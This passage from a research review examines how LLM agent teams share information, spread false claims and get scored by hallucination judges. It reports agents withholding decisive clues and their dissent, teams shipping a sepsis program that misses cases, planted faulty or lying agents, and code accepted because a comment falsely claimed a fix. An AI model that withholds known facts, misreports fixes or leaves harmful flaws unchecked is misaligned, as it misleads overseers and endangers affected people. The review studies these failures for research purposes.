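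Technical faults have also distorted comparisons, sometimes against debate. Ferreira and colleagues at first found debate 1.8 points worse than sampling, but some transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows, and fixing this closed the gap. Batra and colleagues found that the 512-token limit in Choi and colleagues' protocol cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer. Faults can also favour debate. In Batra and colleagues' data, counting unreadable answers as wrong would have raised debate's apparent gain over the first vote from about one point to three, because most of those answers came before the debate began.

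None of these experiments used the strongest current models. In the logic puzzles, stronger models escaped wrong majorities more often, so newer models may gain more from debate on problems they can't reliably solve alone.

Almost all of these debates also gave every agent the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents can't add evidence about the answer beyond the shared prompt, although reading them may still help a model use that evidence. When agents hold different facts, a message can contain information its reader could not have worked out alone.

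## Do agents in a team share and check what each of them knows?

When team members know different facts, the team benefits only if they share the ones that matter. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a group task in which the facts all members know favour a wrong choice, while facts known to only one member each reveal the right one.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose four agents have to hire one of two candidates, Ana or Ben. All four know three points in Ben's favour and one in Ana's. Each agent also knows one more point in Ana's favour that the others don't: she has run a similar project, she speaks the client's language, her references are excellent, or she can start at once. If every point counts equally, all four agents start out preferring Ben, because each knows three points for him and two for Ana. Together they know five points for Ana and three for Ben. An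 agent that hears one new point for Ana has a tie, and after hearing two it should switch to Ana.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. When the researchers divided the information, each student read about only two of the good points but all four bad ones. The best candidate won in 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information, although the researchers had warned the students that others in their group might know different things.

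Stasser and Titus give two reasons why discussion fails to correct the initial bias. People argue for the candidate they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each agent in the hiring example has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. A fact known to all four then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

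### Hidden profiles for language models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a version in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job applicants, investments or properties. It ran 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. Random voting would give the better option a majority about 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

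*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap in an earlier and larger comparison. It tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. After discussion, agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in discussion, at 67.1%.

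Some of these tasks are harder than the hiring example because a fact matters only in combination with another. In one task, agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so neither agent can easily tell that its fact matters.

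People find these tasks difficult too. On three of them, people were right 60.4% of the time with full information and 38.5% when the information was divided among them and they had to discuss it. GPT-4.1 did better than people with full information (73.3%) but worse when it had to get facts from other agents (23.3%).

### Why facts go unsaid

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent share everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. These models could use the facts once they had them. People seem to have more trouble using shared facts. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation suggesting that almost half of human groups would fail even after exchanging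 all their information, because members favour facts that fit their first preference.

Asking agents to share everything was less effective than forcing them to. On three tasks, asking raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, while telling the agents that their colleagues might have different information raised it to 36.7%.

Changing the order of discussion helped more. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, before the agents summed up and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The gain may be smaller in general, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks without this procedure. A similar change helped people in an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, where 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged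 facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they stated preferences first.

Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more forthcoming. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a hidden profile task in which each agent could reveal at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold clues that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that doesn't reason first, was worse at using shared clues but revealed more of the decisive ones, and its groups gained more from discussion.

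Agents can also hold back their disagreement. After each round, the researchers asked every agent for its answer in a separate query that no other agent would see. They call it withholding when an agent that had disagreed with the majority publicly states the majority's answer. Their mathematical model has three rates:

- c, how often an agent that disagrees withholds its own answer
- a, how often an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer in private
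- γ, the net rate at which openly stated disagreement corrects other agents.

If almost everyone starts out wrong, the few correct agents can win over the group only if open disagreement corrects agents faster than withholding converts them, that is, if (1 − c)γ > c × a. This gives a limit on withholding:

c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

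As the equations predict, groups on this task gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above the limit. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. But making agents always state their own answer increased the gain from discussion for only one of four language models. The equations track agents' answers but not the facts they share. They underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, which happened when hidden clues reached the discussion. Getting agents to share what they know may therefore matter more than getting them to disagree openly.

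### Conclusions can't replace facts

Agents often exchange conclusions or confidence levels because these are shorter than the evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that this can leave out all the useful information. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates and need to exchange the connector types to find out whether they match.

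In a fuller version of this task, with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Voting has the same weakness when the evidence is spread across agents, because a vote contains even less information than a probability.

A question from a teammate can help an agent choose what to send. In another test, one agent had a manual of error codes and a second knew which code had come up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. The pair answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked about its code, compared with 74 when the first sent as many entries as would fit. A more compact format removed this advantage for manuals of up to 64 entries.

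Agents can still answer incorrectly after receiving all the facts, though. In Chu and Shen's test with a compact manual of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when allowed to reason for longer. *Silo-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents with separate pieces of data could work out suitable ways to communicate but failed to reach correct joint results from the information they exchanged.

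### A scout that lies

In a hidden profile, every private fact is true, so an agent does best to believe what it hears. Anthropic also tested a case where one source lies. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable.

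Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on road A and 50 km/h on road B. Two honest scouts report 40 for road A, and a third scout lies and reports 80. A listener that averages all three reports gets 53 and wrongly picks road A as the faster road. If only one honest scout had reported on road A, the listener would know that one of the two scouts was wrong but not which. With two against one, it can identify the probable liar and ignore that scout from then on.

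Anthropic compared the models with two policies, one that averages all the scouts' reports and one that excludes a lying scout as soon as two others contradict it. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on route choices held near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible performance.

More suspicion would help a gullible listener here, but it could make a team fail a hidden-profile task. A rule to ignore any claim without a second source would block the scout's lies, but in the hiring example it would also discard all four facts that only one agent knows, and the team would hire Ben. Anthropic therefore argues that simply making agents more or less trusting fixes one failure by making the other worse. Prompts that make agents better at resisting wrong peers but less receptive to right ones have the same problem.

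An agent could tell the two cases apart because the scout's lies contradict what others report about the same road, whereas Ana's excellent references contradict nothing the other agents know. It could distrust sources that others contradict and still accept facts that nobody else can confirm. A liar could get around this by lying only about things no one else can see, so a record of each source's past accuracy would help. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a capable model doesn't have to give up one skill for the other.

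### Giving experts more weight

A team can do much worse than its best-informed member even when it knows who that member is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on a survival exercise, in which the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent in each team had expert information. The team's ranking error was 79% higher than the expert's when the researchers didn't tell the team who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did.

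The transcripts suggest that teams do worse than their expert because the agents compromise. In one, the expert explains that a portable heater should not move up the list, because the crew will be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits control temperature. Another agent acknowledges this and proposes eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse relative to their expert when they compromised more, and so did larger teams. Compromising also limited the damage when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking, since the others only partly adopted its bad advice.

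Those teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The second column gives the results when the researchers told the team which agent had the most expertise on each question.

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
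|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Teams that knew who their expert was fell between 4% and 24% short of that expert's performance, and they beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The paper puts the shortfall for these teams at 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures describe teams that did not know who the expert was. On three tests, identifying the expert was a bigger problem than listening to it. Real teams would find identifying the expert even harder, because they would not have the answer key that the researchers used to choose the expert for each question.

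Knowing who holds which facts may also help with hidden profiles. In a version of the student president task where each agent had private information about a different candidate, naming each agent's speciality cut the team's excess error from 66% to 17%. Both figures are uncertain by about 17 percentage points, but Nicholson and colleagues list naming specialities among the steps that improve decisions in human groups.

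### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also divide a task so thoroughly that no agent checks whether the finished product works. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

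The researchers compared how a single agent and a team resolved this conflict. In the team, a project manager split the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

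Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents.

Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than the team's program. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for whether anyone had noticed the harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether anyone had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they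 caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which could have strengthened the apparent link, though it had to quote evidence for every positive finding.

The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap on a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. That share could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried changing the team. The table shows the average gain in safety over the original team, in percentage points. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

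| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder responsible for overall safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap. The safety lead, by contrast, was the only agent with that job and had authority to change any file.

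The written specification seems to have made each coder more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues infer this because sepsis teams with the specification didn't test the program more or find more problems. Because the goals conflict, greater safety generally meant worse results on cost or views. The gains therefore show that teams moved closer to the choices of a single agent, which the researchers treated as the standard, not that the programs were better overall.

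A model's result on one task also did not reliably predict its result on the other. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on sepsis but the smallest on news (3 points).

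## How does a false claim spread among agents, and how can its spread be miscounted?

A team that never checks its combined work can also build on one member's mistake. If one agent writes that a flight leaves at 09:15 instead of 19:15, a second may plan the morning around it and a third may order the taxi. Researchers study such errors by passing a text down a chain of agents or by linking agents in a network. Many use error injection, planting a false statement in one agent's instructions or output and watching what the others do with it. The experimenter then knows which falsehood to look for, but another agent may mention it without accepting it.

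### A chain that adds and repairs errors

As an illustration, suppose that agents rewrite a text one after another. Each agent adds an error to a clean text with a probability of 0.05 and repairs a faulty text with a probability of 0.2. If a share x of the texts is faulty before a step, the share after it is

0.05 × (1 − x) + 0.8 × x.

| Texts at the start | After one step | After two | After three | In the long run |
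|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 5% | 8.75% | 11.6% | 20% |
| All with a planted error | 80% | 65% | 53.8% | 20% |

If agents add an error to 5% of clean texts at each step and correct 20% of the texts that contain one, the long-run share of texts with an error is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%, whatever the texts were like at the start. A one-step test on clean texts would give an error rate of only 5%. The same agents therefore seem to multiply errors when they start with clean texts and to remove them when the experimenter has planted one in every text.

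In real chains, the two probabilities probably change along the way. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains that handle financial figures and found that the probability of an error escaping rose from 24.6% at one handover to 89.3% at the next. If the repair probability in the illustration fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the long-run faulty share would rise from 20% to 33%. Errors can also pass through several steps before their effects are visible. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, the first symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error's origin.

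### Three models in a row

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into individual claims and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

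They used three main measures to follow the score along a chain, where h₁ is the first agent's score, hᵢ the score at step i and h_L the last agent's score:

- the relative change at each step, (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁
- the total change, h_L − h₁
- the amplification factor, h_L / h₁, which is below 1 if the score fell.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first / last agent | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first / last agent |
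|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 / 0.345 | 0.84 | 0.795 / 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 / 0.272 | 0.64 | 0.789 / 0.769 |

Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents filter out hallucinations but lose some correct content. The evidence for filtering is weaker than the table suggests, because each model appears to have held a fixed position in the sequence. GPT-5.3's average score (0.417564) exactly matches the average for all first agents, as Llama's (0.272413) does for all third agents. Some of the fall in score from first to third agents may therefore come from the change of model rather than from filtering.

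A separate comparison of six model orders helps distinguish the effect of reading earlier answers from the effect of changing the model. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, lower than the 0.418 it scored in first place. When Llama came last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271. If these runs are comparable with the main ones, reading earlier answers accounts for a little over half of the fall, and the change of model accounts for the rest.

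The score itself is hard to interpret. It combines the verdict of a judge with a rule that compares each claim with a list of reference facts. The rule gives a claim the score

((1 − s) + λ × ψ) / (1 + λ),

where s is the claim's similarity in meaning to the nearest reference fact, ψ is its similarity to known patterns of hallucination, and λ sets the weight of the second part. By the paper's definition, ψ is 0.5 for a claim unrelated to any pattern. With λ at 1, even an exact copy of a reference fact would therefore score 0.25. A final score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false.

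The rule also penalizes true claims that are missing from the reference list, so an agent can lower its hallucination score by leaving out details. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers and found that agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, kept 21.3% as hallucinations, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, agents distorted or removed a true claim. These losses help explain how the hallucination score and factual accuracy could fall together. A single agent with retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352 against 0.272) but was more accurate (0.815 against 0.769).

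The paper includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in its design, but gives no results table for either. It therefore doesn't show whether the score would keep falling, or how long a particular false statement persists.

### One faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted errors in six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One method rewrote an agent's role description so that the agent would do its job but slip in subtle mistakes. The other intercepted the agent's messages and replaced some of the lines, by default a fifth of those in each message, with wrong ones. Each system had one faulty agent, and the researchers didn't warn the other agents.

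The damage depended on how the agents were connected. Performance, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent oversees others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent's access to several versions of the same answer. The benefit may therefore come from having more than one agent do the same work, which could also be done in a linear system. Only two systems represented each structure, and they also differed in other ways.

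The average loss was largest for program code, at 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Mistakes in meaning, such as starting a loop at the wrong number, caused larger losses than mistakes in syntax, which other agents noticed more easily. In one case, all six systems accepted a faulty program once it contained a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

Planted errors sometimes improved the result. In one conversation, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake, and the researchers added a second one below it. Another agent noticed only the planted mistake, but when it asked for a correction, the first agent fixed both. In a linear coding team, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct messages restored 96.4% of the performance lost when a role was rewritten.

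These scores measure the quality of the finished work but not whether other agents believed the planted error, since a program can fail because a tester overlooked a bug or found one but had no time to fix it. The models are also old, and newer ones may catch more of these mistakes.

### An honest agent with a false source

An agent that isn't faulty can also spread a falsehood it has read. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the debate's outcome with a vote among three agents that had read the same passages but never exchanged messages. The comparison shows how much of a group's resistance to the falsehood comes from discussion and how much from the agents that never saw the passage.

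With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded other agents who would otherwise have outvoted it. When most or all of the agents had read the passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote.

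Counting how many agents adopt a false answer can misrepresent how persuasive it is. Suppose a misinformed agent disagrees with another agent in 80 of 100 exchanges, an ordinary agent disagrees in 20 of 100, and each wins the other agent over in a quarter of those disagreements. The misinformed agent succeeds 20 times and the ordinary agent five times, though they are equally persuasive. Becker and colleagues therefore counted only agents that disagreed with a source and measured how often they held its answer a turn later.

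By this measure, misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other dissenters. They converted more colleagues because they disagreed more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. Colleagues also adopted the false answer more often when the misinformed agent spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

The debates used only passages that two judges had confirmed as misleading, so they probably overstate the harm from an average false source. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted and all of them had read the false passage. The warning caused no significant loss of accuracy when the passage was true.

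### What the shape of a network changes

In a larger group, a false claim can spread by several routes. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) connected six agents in three ways: a ring, where agents hear only from their neighbours; a fully connected network, where every agent hears from all the others; and a scale-free network, where a few hubs have most of the connections. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The table shows results under attack, for example when one agent had to spread false claims.

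| Network | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.091 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 0.126 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 0.139 | 1.45 | 1.21 |

The hallucination rate was measured by using an automatic verifier to check claims in answers written by real models. Two people labelled 1,000 claims by hand, and their labels showed 92.7% agreement with the verifier's. But a formula and a random draw decided which messages an agent received. The probability that a message entered an agent's context rose with the sender's confidence and influence in the network, and fell with the disagreement between the two agents. Because the formula favours influential senders, the influence of hubs is partly an assumption of the experiment.

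Jamshidi calculates the reproduction number entirely from that formula, by adding up the probabilities for all pairs of agents and dividing by the number of agents. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Jamshidi does not count how many agents adopted a particular claim. An agent has five possible senders in the full network but at most two in a ring, so if every link had the same probability, the full network's reproduction number would be at least 2.5 times the ring's, even if no agent ever believed a message.

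The amplification factor compares the last round with the first, so a factor above 1 doesn't mean a group is worse than a single agent. In the paper's main comparison, the group had a factor of 1.34, but its hallucination rate was 0.118, lower than a single agent's 0.131. Errors grew only under attack. When one agent spread planted claims, the rate rose from 0.082 to 0.146 over five rounds, but without an attack it stayed at about 0.006.

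Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The rate without an attack is 0.018 in one table and 0.006 in another. The paper reports 31,608 answers, or 24 per question, but six agents would write 30 in five rounds. The ranking of the networks is plausible, but the exact values deserve little weight.

Other work gives reason to doubt even the ranking. *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (2025), which uses equations rather than language models, concludes that scale-free networks suppress misinformation because their hubs coordinate the whole network. Whether hubs help or harm seems to depend on the assumptions made about their behavior.

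*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found that network structure mostly affected how fast false beliefs spread. With Qwen models, agents stopped newly accepting a claim after 3.7 rounds on average in a network of two communities and after 5.1 in a fully connected one. Changing the structure alone offered little protection. Susceptibility varied much more between model families than between network structures, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

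### When a report of an error counts as an error

All these counts depend on recognizing when an agent has accepted a false claim. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes how one study failed to recognize this and withdraws the study's main conclusion.

In the study, three agents planned a trip for two people. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. Six facts were fixed, including the destination, the airport and the dates. Rodrigues gave the booking agent a wrong destination and airport and told it to repeat them in every update. The advisor got the weather for the wrong month, and the planner's records covered only part of the trip. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in another, called broadcast, each agent received everything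 the others wrote.

A judge compared each output with the six facts and flagged every statement incompatible with them. The first version of the study, posted in June 2026, reported that broadcast raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and called this contamination. In a later, unpublished revision, the increase was larger, from 0.289 to 0.554. But many of the flagged outputs came from agents that had noticed the booking agent's mistake and said so.

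An asserted error is a false value that an output states as its own. An attributed error is one that it only reports as somebody else's claim. A judge that flags both is counting mentions:

mentioned = asserted + attributed.

Suppose the destination is Rome and the booking agent wrongly has Vienna. The table classifies five invented sentences.

| Sentence | Asserted | Attributed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
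| The flights to Vienna are booked. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day one begins at the Colosseum in Rome. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome will be warm and dry. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The booking agent lists Vienna, but the brief says Rome. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Booking has Vienna, so please confirm before I suggest restaurants in Rome. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents work alone, they might write the first three sentences. One of the three outputs then both mentions and asserts the wrong city, Vienna. If the agents can read one another's messages, the planner and the advisor might write the last two sentences instead of the second and third. All three outputs then mention Vienna, but only one asserts it. If the booking agent then answers that its record lists Vienna and the brief lists Rome, no output asserts the error any longer, but the judge's score remains three out of three.

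Rodrigues rescored the revision's 1,832 saved outputs with three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For each fact, the judges classified the output as asserting a wrong value, attributing a wrong value to another source, asserting the right value or not addressing the fact, and the majority label was used. The table gives the rates for the main comparison, in which the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

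| Score | No messages | Broadcast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The change in asserted errors has a 95% confidence interval from −0.046 to +0.004, so the data show no increase. Planners and advisors wrote 50 outputs under broadcast, and none asserted the wrong destination. In 49 of them, they attributed the wrong destination to another source, and in the remaining one they gave only the right destination.

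Simple reporting can account for almost all of the increase in mentions. The judges checked six facts in each of eight outputs per trial, for 48 possible flags. The planner and the advisor produced five of those outputs. If all five mention the wrong city and the wrong airport, they add ten of the 48 flags, or 0.208. The attributed errors of these two agents actually added 0.204 on those two facts.

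The original judge made the same kind of mistake even when there were no messages between agents. It flagged the trip length in every output from a planner working alone. The new judges found that only 5% of those outputs asserted a wrong length. In most of the others, the planner had correctly pointed out that its records didn't cover the whole trip.

The first version's figures can't be corrected this way because its runs saved only the judge's summaries. A repeat of that experiment reproduced the rates, so Rodrigues withdraws the interpretation but not the numbers.

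### How firm is the correction?

The new result rests on ten broadcast trials and 25 trials without messages, all from one experimental setup whose instructions asked agents to flag conflicts. No person has yet checked the judges' labels, although Rodrigues selected 120 outputs for human labelling before the rescoring began. The three judges agreed well with one another, which shows that they applied the categories similarly, but not that a human reader would agree with them.

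The new score can detect asserted errors, since the rate rose from 0.005 in teams without planted errors to 0.125 in teams with them. But 97% of that increase came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values. The judges might be worse at noticing when another agent adopts a wrong value without saying so.

In November 2026, Rodrigues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the outputs again, each under six different prompts. By these labels, asserted errors barely changed in six of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, fell in five and rose by 0.025 in one. Two of the decreases are weak evidence because many of Sonnet's replies ended before the labels were complete.

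In new trials, with 40 per condition, the direction of broadcast's effect depended on how the judges' verdicts were combined. Broadcast lowered asserted errors by 0.051 when both judges had to agree on an error, but raised them by 0.016 (interval 0.002 to 0.030) when one judge was enough. Both results are far below the original increase of 0.265.

Rodrigues also removed the instructions to flag conflicts from some of the new trials. Mentions still increased under broadcast, and by more than before, so the instructions alone don't explain why the agents reported conflicts.

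Results also differed between models. When the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, two of the 40 outputs from planners and advisors asserted the wrong destination. A judge that checked each statement separately found a small increase of 0.044 in asserted errors for this model. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, broadcast cut asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 in 16 trials per condition, while mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. A capable model may therefore use other agents' messages to correct errors, although only Claude models judged those trials.

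### Scoring what agents assert

Rodrigues recommends labelling each fact in the four ways described above and reporting only asserted errors as hallucinations. A study should report the attributed rate alongside the asserted rate, as a measure of how often agents encounter one another's errors. It should also include a comparison in which agents are known to assert false values, to show that its hallucination score can rise. The judges should come from companies other than the agents' own, and the study should report results for each judge and have people check a sample.

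The choice of score can change which system looks best. An agent that ignores a colleague's mistake gets a better mention score than one that reports it, so a developer who relied on that score would favour teams that hide disagreement. An agent that stops work to ask about the destination may still have failed its task, and a measure of task completion should record that failure.

*Hallucination Cascade* and *Collective Hallucination* both split answers into claims and check each one against facts or evidence. Neither describes a separate label for errors that an agent attributes to another agent. If the splitting turns "the first agent says X" into the claim "X", an agent that quotes a false claim to criticize it is counted the same as one that repeats it as true. Agents in a fully connected network see more of one another's errors and have more to criticize, so some of the higher error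 rate there could come from criticism. Relabelling the saved answers to separate criticism from agreement would show how much of it does.

Separating assertions from reports still misses influence that leaves no visible claim. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three commercial models judged in turn whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled in the 2025 campaign. Each passed only its position and a reason to the next. The study compared runs in which some models saw a small set of real social media comments with matched runs without them. When later models couldn't see the comments, the shift in position shrank by 54% over two handovers, leaving nearly half. The models almost never repeated the comments' claims, so a judge reading only the transcripts would have had almost nothing to flag.

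## Which agent and which step caused the error?

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it began, but when a team of agents fails on its own, the test usually records only the wrong final answer. If a team calculates the years between two events and reports 101 instead of 105, one agent may have looked up a wrong date or another may have subtracted incorrectly. Both errors score zero, but a developer would have to fix them differently. A right answer can also hide mistakes, such as when both dates are two years too late.

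Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible. Researchers define "responsible" in different ways.

### Where an error begins

Under one definition, the responsible step is the first that departs from the truth, or from the agent's sources and instructions. Qiu and colleagues use this definition in the agent part of their test, HaluCheck. Under the other, it is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this the decisive error. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive error is the smallest t for which

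Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

Suppose a team of agents has to work out how many years passed between the openings of the Eiffel Tower and the Channel Tunnel. The tower opened in 1889 and the tunnel in 1994, so the answer is 105. The table describes an invented log of five messages. The last column assumes that the later agents use whatever they receive.

| Message | Agent | Content | Accurate? | Final answer if this message were corrected |
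|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The tunnel links England and Belgium; both opening years are needed | No | 101 |
| 2 | First researcher | The tower opened in 1889 | Yes | – |
| 3 | Second researcher | The tunnel opened in 1990 | No | 105 |
| 4 | Calculator | 1990 − 1889 = 101 | Yes, for these dates | – |
| 5 | Checker | Both dates are right and the answer is 101 | No | 105 |

Under the first definition, the planner is at fault, because the tunnel runs to France. But correcting message 1 wouldn't change the answer. The earliest message whose correction leads to 105 is message 3, which gives the year the two tunnelling teams met under the sea, so the second researcher is at fault under the second definition.

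*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition: the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Failure doesn't count as inevitable while a later agent still has the job of catching the error, so this definition would blame the checker. A developer needs to know about message 3 to improve the research and about message 5 to improve the checking.

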